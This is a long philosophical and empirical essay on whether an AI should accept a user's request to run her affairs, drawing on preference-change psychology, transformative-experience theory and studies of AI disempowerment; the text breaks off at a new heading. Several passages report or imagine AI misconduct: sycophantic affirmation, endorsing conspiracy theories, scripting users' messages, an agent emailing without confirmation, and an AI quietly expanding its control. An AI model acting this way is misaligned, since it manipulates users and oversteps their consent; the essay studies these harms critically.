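Bruckner's question would give the same result in each row, provided that Mara endorses her preference on reflection.

If Mara has lost the skill, taking control back might mean a year of relearning and some expensive mistakes. Enoch does not count a preference as adaptive if it merely responds to real burdens like these. Mara might say that she would love to run her own affairs if she still could, but that it isn't worth the trouble now. That would be a sensible reason to keep the AI in charge, but it would not justify the original handover, which created the trouble.

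Barnes's warning applies most directly if Mara never had the skill. She has lost nothing, and an outsider who insists that she would value control if she had experienced it assumes that control would be good for her. But suppose her parents taught her brothers about money and told her that it was not for girls. On Enoch's account, that injustice may have shaped her request before the AI was involved. The AI could then be granting a request that was not fully autonomous, even though it had done nothing wrong. Offering to teach her would be better than refusing her request.

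If the AI removed the option, it matters a great deal whether Mara came to prefer the handover before or after the removal. If she settled on the handover in the second year and lost the option in the fourth, the removal wronged her but did not produce her preference. She may also have adapted only in part. If she now prefers the AI to an expensive human manager, she has accepted it over that one alternative, but that does not mean she has accepted having only those two options. Enoch makes the same point about people who choose the best of a bad set of options.

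Mongin points out that even a plan to stop caring, which looks like the most innocent version of Mara's case, can be impure. A soldier who asks to go to the front may only be closing off his retreat, or he may also hope that combat will make him braver. If it does, he will have planned the change, but it will have happened through unconscious adaptation. Mara could similarly give up her decisions hoping to stop missing them, or ask the AI to wean her off them by hidden methods. She would have chosen the goal without controlling the process. Enoch adds that someone who deliberately arranges to be less autonomous later probably succeeds, though he finds such cases complicated. If Mara's plan works, her contentment after five years shows that she got the attitude she wanted, but not that she was wise to want it.

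## Do people come to like what they cannot undo?

If the AI removed Mara's option of taking control back and she then came to prefer the handover, Elster would suspect that she had adapted to losing that option. Psychologists have tested whether people adapt in this way by comparing how they feel about things they can and cannot exchange, and about rules that will certainly take effect and rules that might not. None of these experiments involved an AI, and many concerned small things such as posters, so they are better evidence that such effects exist than of how strong they would be for Mara.

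### Does choosing something make people like it more?

The oldest experiments tested whether merely choosing something changes what people prefer. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has just chosen a poster dislikes thinking about its faults, so she comes to think better of it. If this is right, Mara might favour the handover more as soon as she had asked for it.

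But Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's design can give this result even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides more information about what the person liked all along. Suppose 100 people all rank poster A two places above poster B. In fact, 75 of them like A enough to put it four places above B, and the other 25 would put B four places above A if they ranked more carefully. Everyone chooses the poster they really prefer and then ranks them again, this time accurately. For the 75 who chose A, its lead grows by two places. For the 25 who chose B, it moves from two places behind to four places ahead, a gain of six. The average gain for the chosen poster is

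0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 places,

although all 100 people liked the posters exactly as much as before.

Researchers often left out people like those 25 and compared the rest with a control group that made no choice, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the remaining 75 would show a gain of two places, while a control group with the same mix of opinions would show none on average.

Chen and Risen measured how much choosing changes preferences by varying when people chose. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose between the two rankings, and the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking, and the print they were about to choose had already gained 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.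 In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterward, a larger difference but of borderline significance (p = 0.06).

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind this criticism was wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. But the experiments don't depend on the theorem, and other researchers went on to correct the experimental designs. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that unpublished null results explained it. If two groups differed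 by that much, a random person from the group that had already chosen would show a larger shift than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time.

Choosing seems to change preferences, but only modestly, and perhaps not in every setting. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports no such effect in a large preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk.

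Someone defending Mara's later approval can also use the criticism of Brehm's design. If she likes the handover more after a month than she expected to, she has not necessarily talked herself into it. Her request may have reflected what she wanted more accurately than her forecast did.

### When the choice is final

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like something more when they cannot exchange it. They taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Half the students reported how they felt about the prints some days later, and the rest only predicted how they would feel.

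The students who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could. The students making predictions did not expect this. Only one student who had the option asked to swap, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. The difference remained about a week after the option expired, but by then it was only marginally significant.

One weakness of the experiment was that students knew before choosing whether their choice was final, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, 60 students ranked nine posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. After they chose, the researchers told some that the choice was final and the rest that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher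 on average than before, while those who could exchange theirs showed no reliable change. The problem with Brehm's design does not explain this difference, because both groups had already chosen and the students who could exchange were picked at random.

Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of the poster experiment to 89 other people, and 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. People apparently want the option without realising that it may make them less satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people keep looking for faults in a choice while they can still change it, and start looking for virtues once they can't.

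These results are plausible, but only 25 students in the photograph experiment and 29 in the poster experiment reported how they actually felt, and the main differences only just reached statistical significance. Gilbert and Ebert think that being able to reverse a decision could make people more satisfied when they know little about what they are choosing and a mistake would be serious. Their examples are a home, a job and a marriage partner, and the AI would be choosing the first two for Mara.

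### When a restriction is certain

People sometimes value a freedom more when somebody threatens it, which psychologists call *reactance*. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people resent a restriction while it is still uncertain, but *rationalise* it, or find reasons to think well of it, once it is certain.

In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect only if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only about the experts, frequent drivers were more favourable to lower limits if the change was definite and less favourable if it depended on a vote. Students who seldom drove showed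 neither effect.

To check whether the students had simply taken a definite law as a sign of good policy, the researchers gave 258 Americans similar information about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Under that explanation, the ban's location shouldn't have mattered. But participants valued phone use less when the definite ban was American than when it was Indian. When the ban was merely likely, they valued phone use more if the ban was American, even if they had read that there was only a small chance that officials would reject it.

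This makes it harder to say what Mara would feel if she could end the handover. She might resent it because she could still get out of it, and then her disapproval would also be a poor guide to how good it was. But the participants were waiting for officials to decide, while Mara would decide for herself, which may provoke less resentment. The experiments also varied whether a restriction would begin, not whether anyone could reverse it later. Laurin and colleagues accept that people may be unable to rationalise some restrictions that are certain to take effect, because they are too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

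The change in attitude may also depend on whether people notice the restriction. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were aware of it but had little mental capacity to think about it. Mara asked for the handover because she was tired, so she may be poorly placed to object if the AI gradually takes on more than she offered without telling her.

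There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which people rationalised a change more just after it took effect than just before. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. However, many other things, including news coverage, could have altered people's opinions in the same few days.

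### When an outcome only seems likely

Approval of an outcome can also rise before it happens. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) report a survey of 288 people in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each survey contained an invented expert forecast, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats tended to rate each candidate as more desirable when the forecast made him more likely to win, even if they opposed him. The trend was weakest for Democrats rating Bush, where it was only marginally significant. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

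A forecast also shows how popular a candidate is, so some partisans may just have followed the crowd. In the second experiment, which avoided this problem, 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change at 20%, 50% or 80%. As a large increase became more likely, students rated it as less undesirable, and as a large decrease became less likely, they rated it as less desirable. The chance of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

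This seems to conflict with the finding that people resent restrictions that are likely but not certain. One possible explanation is that a tuition increase costs students money without forbidding them anything, so it may provoke less reactance than a ban. The handover would both affect Mara's finances and take decisions away from her, and neither set of experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

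If people do find outcomes more attractive once they expect them, asking Mara beforehand may also give a biased answer. An assistant could make her more willing to agree by telling her that nearly everyone would let an AI run their affairs within a few years, even if it gave her no reason to think the change would be good for her.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) shows a serious problem with asking Mara for her reasons to check whether her approval is sound. In the experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

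Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and they detected at most 26% even when later reports were counted. With unlimited time and pairs of faces that looked quite different, they still immediately noticed no more than 27%. Judges who didn't know which photographs had been swapped rated the reasons participants gave for swapped and unswapped choices as equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so they had not entirely lost track of what they first preferred. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

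The swap can also change later preferences. Johansson et al. (2013) had participants choose between the same pairs again and rate each face individually. The second time, participants more often chose the faces they had initially rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. This is good evidence that their preferences changed, because their first choices showed that they had preferred the other face.

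*Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method from photographs of strangers to investments and pensions, where people might be more careful. It describes a wider literature in which many participants miss changes to their choices, even when researchers take attention and engagement into account. Mara would probably notice if the AI accepted a job in a city where she had refused to live, but she might not notice if it chose a slightly riskier pension and later described it as the one she had wanted. A dated record of her original wishes that the AI could not edit would be a better check than asking her to explain them afterwards.

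### Revocable and irrevocable handovers

Suppose a company offers two versions of the handover, one that users can end at any time and one that they cannot, and surveys both groups after a year. In the invented figures below, half the handovers in each version are good for the user.

| Version | Users who approve of a good handover | Users who approve of a bad handover | Overall approval | Chance that an approved handover was good |
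|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Irrevocable | 90% | 70% | 80% | 56% |

Both versions were good for exactly half of their users, so the company would be wrong to conclude that the irrevocable version is better because 80% of its users approve. Approval of that version is weaker evidence that it was good for the user.

Approval can rise without becoming less informative. If making the handover irrevocable raised approval from 80% to 90% for good handovers and from 40% to 45% for bad ones, an approved handover would still have a 67% chance of being good. The experiments don't directly show which pattern to expect. But Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people reinterpret an outcome mainly when it disappoints them and they can't change it. That would raise approval more for bad handovers than for good ones, since most users would be pleased with a good handover anyway.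 So there is some reason to trust Mara's approval more if she can still take back control of her decisions. This gives some experimental support, though not very strong, to Elster's condition that she know she is free to do otherwise.

If an irrevocable handover makes Mara more content, that may be a genuine benefit. But an irrevocable refusal could make her more content with running her own affairs in the same way, so the benefit would come from settling the matter and would not favour the handover. She would also lose the chance to correct a serious mistake, which matters much more with a job than with a poster.

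The effect could be weaker for Mara than in the laboratory because a badly managed budget, unlike a disappointing poster, keeps causing trouble, and unpaid bills are hard to reinterpret. It could also be stronger, because people rationalised speed limits and tuition changes only when they had something at stake, and Mara has a great deal at stake. The photograph experiment followed students for about eleven days, so it can't show how someone would feel after five years.

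Even in the revocable version, the company should not assume that every user who stays is satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert point out that shops can afford to accept returns because most dissatisfied customers never bring anything back, and that some shops make returns difficult on purpose. If Mara has to find twelve passwords and write to three banks before she can manage her own money again, she may stay with the AI just to avoid the work.

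## Whose verdict counts if the handover changes the person?

The students in these experiments changed their minds about posters or tuition fees, but presumably still wanted much the same things from life. Years of having an AI make her decisions could change Mara more deeply. For instance, she might stop caring about her independence and care much more about her free time. She would then judge the handover by different standards from those she had when she asked for it, and neither judgment need be mistaken.

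### Choosing a life without knowing what it is like

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. Her friends, who have all become vampires, tell her that their lives have a meaning they lacked before, that modern vampires drink only animal blood, and that they can't explain to a mere human what being a vampire is like. Paul thinks the person can't rationally decide by comparing what the two lives would be like, because she can't know what a vampire's life is like until she is living it.

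Becoming a vampire is *epistemically transformative*, meaning that it teaches a person something she could learn only by going through it. It is also *personally transformative*, meaning that it changes what she most cares about. Someone who tastes the fruit durian for the first time learns what it tastes like but keeps her values, so that experience is only epistemically transformative. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, gives having a child, joining the military and emigrating as examples of experiences that can be both.

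Mara can probably imagine a handover more easily than life as a vampire, because her parents once ran her affairs and she may know somebody whose spouse handles all the money. But she can't easily tell how much she would care about her independence after five years without it.

Paul proposes that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, explains that this discovery is supposed to have value whether or not the new experiences are good. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this avoids the problem by leaving out everything else the person cares about. A person could just as well consider only the moral value of each option.

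The proposal doesn't suit Mara very well, since she is tired rather than curious. It also doesn't clearly favour the handover. If the AI's earlier predictions are right, five more years of running her own affairs would make her someone who rates keeping control at 9 out of 10, and that future self is also unfamiliar to her now.

### Asking people who have already changed

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Suppose everyone who has opened a certain box reports an amazing new experience and seems to be living a more fulfilling life. Someone with no idea what is inside can rationally open the box on that evidence. Harman also doubts that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul says. Before having a child, she had a sister seven years younger and had loved a close friend's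 baby, and loving her own child felt much as she had imagined.

Mara could therefore ask people who have already let an AI run their affairs. Paul worries that such witnesses have changed. The vampires recommend their life by vampire standards, and Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires.

Harman similarly considers whether parents may call their lives better only because they love their children. She suggests asking witnesses for their reasons. If a man says he is better off because the AI moved him to the town where he met his husband, he has told Mara little about her own prospects. A witness who compares what he gained with what he lost is more useful.

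This check works for attachment, but less well for changed values. Someone who no longer cares about independence can compare his gains and losses honestly and still leave out his lost independence. Mara could instead ask for facts, such as how many hours he saved or whether he still understands his pension, and judge them herself. But then she would be relying on her present values, and the dispute is about whether those values should decide the matter.

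Pettigrew suggests treating one's future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. In a simplified example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no reason to think she is unusual can expect a value of

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

The scores that the AI predicts for Mara would have to be averages of this kind. Paul thinks that people who choose by such averages give up making the decision for themselves. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about what the person herself will value. That seems right if she resembles the people in the survey, but the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that anyone belongs to many groups with different averages. The first people to hand everything to an AI may be busier or more trusting than Mara.

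### Giving each Mara a weight

Even a perfect forecast would not settle what Mara should do if her present and future values conflict. Pettigrew treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing for all of them as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. On his view, for each option Mara should take a weighted average of how much her selves value the life it leads to, then pick the option with the highest average.

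Suppose Mara now rates the handover 6 and keeping control 4. The later scores below are the ones the AI predicted for the question of whether she would be glad.

| Which Mara | Her score for the handover | Her score for keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Present Mara | 6 | 4 |
| Later Mara, if the AI agrees | 5 | 4 |
| Later Mara, if the AI declines | 2 | 9 |

On Pettigrew's method, each later Mara rates only the life she is actually living. Her 4 for keeping control after a handover drops out, and so does her 2 for the handover after a refusal. If present Mara has weight w and later Mara has the rest, the totals are

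agreeing = 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

declining = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

Agreeing scores higher than declining only if 5 + w is more than 9 − 5w, so w must exceed two thirds. If present Mara has a weight of one half, declining scores 6.5 and agreeing 5.5. If she has a weight of four fifths, agreeing scores 5.8 and declining 5.

This calculation doesn't count gladness, and Pettigrew's paper on nudging gives an example of why it shouldn't. A man values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He wants a child now and would be glad of one later, yet by his own standards his life would be far worse. If his present values get three quarters of the weight and his later values get the rest, adopting scores 99 and remaining childless scores 120. The endorsement test would not detect this, even if someone applied it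 both before and after the adoption.

Under this method, a reader should sometimes choose a book that she will later wish she had swapped for another, because if she had read the other one, she would have valued it even less than she values the one she chose. Pettigrew accepts this awkward consequence.

The answer for Mara depends heavily on how much weight each of her selves gets, and Pettigrew does not think there is one correct weighting. In his view, people owe at least some weight to each of their selves, unless a self has morally abhorrent values. They may owe more to a self whom the decision affects heavily, or to a past self whose sacrifices they benefit from. Within those limits, they can choose the weights themselves. Suppose Mara spent her twenties paying off debts so that she would never depend on anyone, and that this past self would rate the handover 1 and keeping control 8.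 If her present self gets a weight of 0.6 and her past and later selves get 0.2 each, keeping control scores 5.8 and the handover scores 4.8.

Pettigrew also thinks it reasonable to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. Otherwise, people in an oppressive society should sometimes learn to like the oppression instead of fighting it, if they would end up content enough. Similarly, an AI could make almost any handover count as the best option by making Mara content enough with it. Giving less weight to a later Mara whose values are very different limits this.

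In Mara's case, however, the same rule favours the handover. Her scores would stay close to her present ones after a handover but change greatly after a refusal. If her present scores get half the weight after a handover and three quarters after a refusal, agreeing scores 5.5 and declining 5.25. The rule protects Mara from an AI that would remould her, but it also gives less weight to her later view if she declines and learns to love running her own life.

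An AI and Mara could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it should take over. On Pettigrew's view of nudging, someone who merely thinks that a person discounts her future too heavily should respect her view, unless misleading evidence led her to it. If she has never thought about how much her later selves should count, others need strong evidence of what she would decide. Pettigrew worries that governments, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, could otherwise shape what people want. An AI can ask Mara how much it should matter that she might have come to love her independence, so it doesn't need to guess.

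### Putting the scores on one scale

The two-thirds threshold also depends on all three Maras using the same scale. If Mara scores cautiously after a handover, the earlier conversion turns her 5 into a 10. Agreeing to the request then scores 10 − 4w, which is more than 9 − 5w at every possible weight, even if present Mara's score counts for nothing.

A smaller correction, adding 3 to both of that Mara's scores, also matters. She still prefers the handover by the same amount, but agreeing now scores 8 − 2w and wins once w exceeds one third. So we need to know more than how strongly each Mara prefers one arrangement to the other.

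One simple remedy is to score everyone's worst imaginable outcome 0 and their best 1. But Pettigrew points out that a man could then raise the score of his lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures. Another remedy is to look for something Mara values equally before and after the change. She may enjoy chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but any complete life she rates either includes the handover or doesn't, and her opinion of the handover has changed.

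Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Later Mara might judge that her opinion of the handover has fallen by as much as her opinions of two flats used to differ. Two suitable matches of this kind fix the scale. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on her remembering her old preferences accurately, and people who failed to notice a swapped photograph might not. It also relies on the judgments of later Mara, who doesn't exist yet, so before deciding, the AI would have to estimate her answers from those of other people.

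### Can the earlier self bind the later one?

A weighted average gives every self some say, but a famous example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that the earlier self should sometimes decide alone. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, he has become bourgeois and asks her to do so.

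Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, even though a person who has received a promise can normally release the other party from it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man to whom Anna made the promise, and so cannot release her.

Mara never asked the AI for such a promise. Even if she had, her case would be weaker than Pyotr's, because his document also protects peasants who would otherwise lose the land, while a promise to Mara would mainly protect the wishes of a self who no longer exists.

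Parfit's explanation also limits what the earlier self may decide for the later one. If the older Pyotr really is someone else, then the younger one gave away another man's inheritance. Similarly, present Mara has less right to sign away later Mara's freedom the less they are the same person. Parfit argues that commitments, like desert, may weaken as the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves weaken.

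Parfit also argues that a person who cares less about her distant future need not be irrational. He thinks great imprudence may instead be morally wrong, and that this strengthens the case for paternalism. An AI could use this argument to decline Mara's request, saying that it was protecting a later person from a choice Mara made while tired. The argument is fairly strong if the handover is irreversible, but weaker if later Mara can take her decisions back in an afternoon, because present Mara is then not imposing much on her.

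### Changes that nobody decides on

All of these approaches assume that the person makes a decision at some point. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, argued that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment. She uses "opting" to mean making a big decision that transforms the person and that the person knows cannot be undone. In one of her examples, a man puts off having children because he doesn't want to become as boring as his friends who are parents. He eventually has a child, becomes just as boring, and is happy. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a neutral standpoint from which to say whether he chose well, since he judges by different values before and after the change.

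Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire new values gradually. For example, a student might take a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, which she doesn't yet enjoy. She knows she only partly grasps what is good about it, and she keeps working to understand it better. For Callard, the later self's view has special authority in this case because the student is trying to learn to hear what her later self will hear.

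If Mara wanted to become good at managing money, the opinion of a later, competent Mara would deserve this kind of respect, and an AI could help by teaching her. A handover is harder to see as aspiration, because the AI does the work and she may not be trying to value anything new. It could still help her aspire to something else, such as learning to paint, if she wanted the free time for that. But her later contentment with being managed would not have the authority of the music student's judgment, because she never set out to become content with it.

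Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with *drifting*, in which someone takes one small step after another and sees only afterwards that they added up to a big change. An AI may be more likely to end up running someone's life through drifting than through opting. Suppose Mara rates doing everything herself 6, letting the AI handle her letters 5, and a full handover 4. After a year of the AI handling her letters, she would rate that arrangement 8 and a full handover 7. After a year of the full handover, she would rate it 10.

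If Mara considers the whole change at once, she may find the final Mara so alien that she gives that Mara's verdict only a quarter of the weight. The full handover then scores 5.5, less than the 6 for doing everything herself, so she turns it down. But if she considers handing over only the letters, the next Mara seems familiar and her verdict gets half the weight. This option scores 6.5, so she agrees. A year later, she scores that arrangement at 8 and the full handover at 8.5, so she agrees again. Each choice is reasonable, but whether she accepts the full handover depends on whether she considers it all at once or in two steps.

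Mara's handover could be a transformation even without a dramatic moment. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually. The question is whether Mara's values have changed or only her routines. If she would still be upset to find that the AI had turned down an old friend's invitation, perhaps she has just stopped writing her own letters. If she no longer sees why anyone would want to answer such an invitation personally, her values have changed.

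Small steps also have advantages, because Mara can learn from each one and can stop. But to stop at a sensible point, she has to notice how far she has gone. She chose each step but not the overall change, and if the AI's maker ordered the steps so that each would make the next more acceptable, then the maker chose that change. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode with Paul, *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), raised the similar question of whether people deciding how to use social media should go by the preferences they have now or those they will have as users.

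Before taking on a new kind of decision, an AI could show Mara everything it already decides for her and ask whether she would agree to the whole list if she were starting today. But she would be answering after the earlier steps had already changed her, so it would help if the dated record of her original wishes listed the decisions she never wanted to give up.

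## What do AI users say after handing over a decision?

Few people have handed over as much as Mara wants to, but many already ask an AI assistant what to write to a partner or whether to leave a job. Some later tell it how things went. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar ones.

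They were looking for *disempowerment*, by which they mean that someone has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They looked for three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential*. The AI could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
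- *Value judgment distortion potential*. The user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*. The user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Moderate action distortion potential, where someone regularly delegates significant decisions, was much more common, at about 1 in 113. Moderate or severe distortion potential of some kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

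Mara's request would probably count as severe action distortion potential, because she wants to hand over many decisions in several areas of her life. That classification would not mean the handover had harmed her. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to put someone else in charge, and by their definition the handover disempowers Mara only if it distorts her beliefs, value judgments or actions.

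### Scripts and orders

When people delegated actions, Claude most often supplied a complete script. One group of users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and got exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. They appeared to send each message almost unchanged and then came back for the next one. Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some who depended heavily on the AI asked whether they should shower or eat first.

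Users seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency, and Claude as going along with it. Many of these exchanges were therefore small requests to delegate a decision, which the AI granted. What users said afterwards is some of the little evidence available about how people feel when an AI agrees to such a request.

### Ratings before and after people acted

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared the share of thumbs up in each category with the overall share. They also looked for *actualised* distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief, or had judged or acted against their own values.

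| What the AI could distort | Actualised cases in the one-week sample | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where it was actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 2,100 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | About 1 in 5,600 conversations | Above average | Below average |

Users liked conversations with disempowerment potential more than other conversations. Their opinion was much lower when they had sent a message that Claude wrote or coached them to write and later found that it didn't sound like them. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Several had damaged a relationship or been blocked by the other person.

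By contrast, most people who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them and expressed no regret. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some had lost money or got into legal trouble. Conversations of this kind still got above-average ratings.

Suppose the AI writes to Mara's oldest friend in a tone she would never use. When the friend replies, hurt, Mara can see what went wrong, and her regret will count against the AI under the endorsement test. If the AI instead wrongly convinces her that this friend is exploiting her, and she ends the friendship, she has lost more but may thank the AI for warning her. The test works in the first case because she still has the judgment to recognise the mistake. In the second, the AI has damaged that judgment, so her thanks would fail Ronald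 Dworkin's condition that a change must not weaken a person's ability to reflect on it.

### How much the ratings can show

Part of the contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases. They often recognised actualised distortion of actions or value judgments by the user's regret, and they give this as the reason for the low ratings. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was pleased with it would usually not have counted as a case, so the ratings don't show that most people who send such messages regret it. The evidence about false beliefs is a bigger problem for the endorsement test, because people approved of conversations that had apparently harmed them.

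The same method makes distorted value judgments especially hard to find, because a person who hasn't noticed her values shift sees nothing to complain about. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. They found no actualised cases in the one-week sample but report a rating for such cases in the feedback data. That data covers a year and probably over-represents conversations that users found unusually good or bad, so it may include cases that the one-week sample did not.

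The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never returned to say so. The descriptions of what users said after acting come from two groups of about 50 cases each, and the AI-written summaries did not always match the conversations. Ratings were optional and applied to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them what they wanted to say.

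Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the high ratings could reflect a "robust human desire to defer". If so, some users might still be glad, after careful thought and with full information, that an AI had told them what to do. Mara could be one of them. A thumbs up can't show whether a user has a lasting wish to defer or was just relieved to have an answer. To find out, researchers would have to ask users again much later, when they knew how their decisions had turned out.

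### Comparing different replies

Experiments can provide the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI, which readily affirmed what they had done, or one that did not. Those with the sycophantic AI were about 25% surer than the others that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

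Nobody could check who had been at fault in those conflicts. But the results were similar in an experiment with 804 people that used invented conflicts, based on cases where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. People gave higher ratings to the AI that moved them further from that judgment. Each person was randomly assigned an AI, so the higher ratings can't be due to satisfied users being more likely to leave a rating.

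People gave these ratings right after the conversation, and they might become less impressed with time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Compared with people who had a neutral AI, those with a sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

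They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). A survey only about the AI would have missed this small difference. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Whether people want to keep using an AI is therefore a poor measure of how the rest of their life is going.

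### Regret when the AI does a good job

None of those experiments let an AI act for anyone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send emails. In one of five tasks, the agent emailed a professor, using a test account, without showing the students the message first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. On a 5-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the students averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

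Most of them thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases like this, where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Mara could similarly be happy with the job the AI accepted for her but unhappy that it accepted before she had seen the offer, even though her request covered both.

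Of the five tasks, the email also got the lowest score for success, 3.70 out of 5, so the quality of the email may explain some of the discomfort. The students answered within a single session of about 45 minutes. After a year of acceptable emails, they might no longer want to check each one, either because they had good reason to trust the agent or because they had got used to not being asked.

### Asking again after days or weeks

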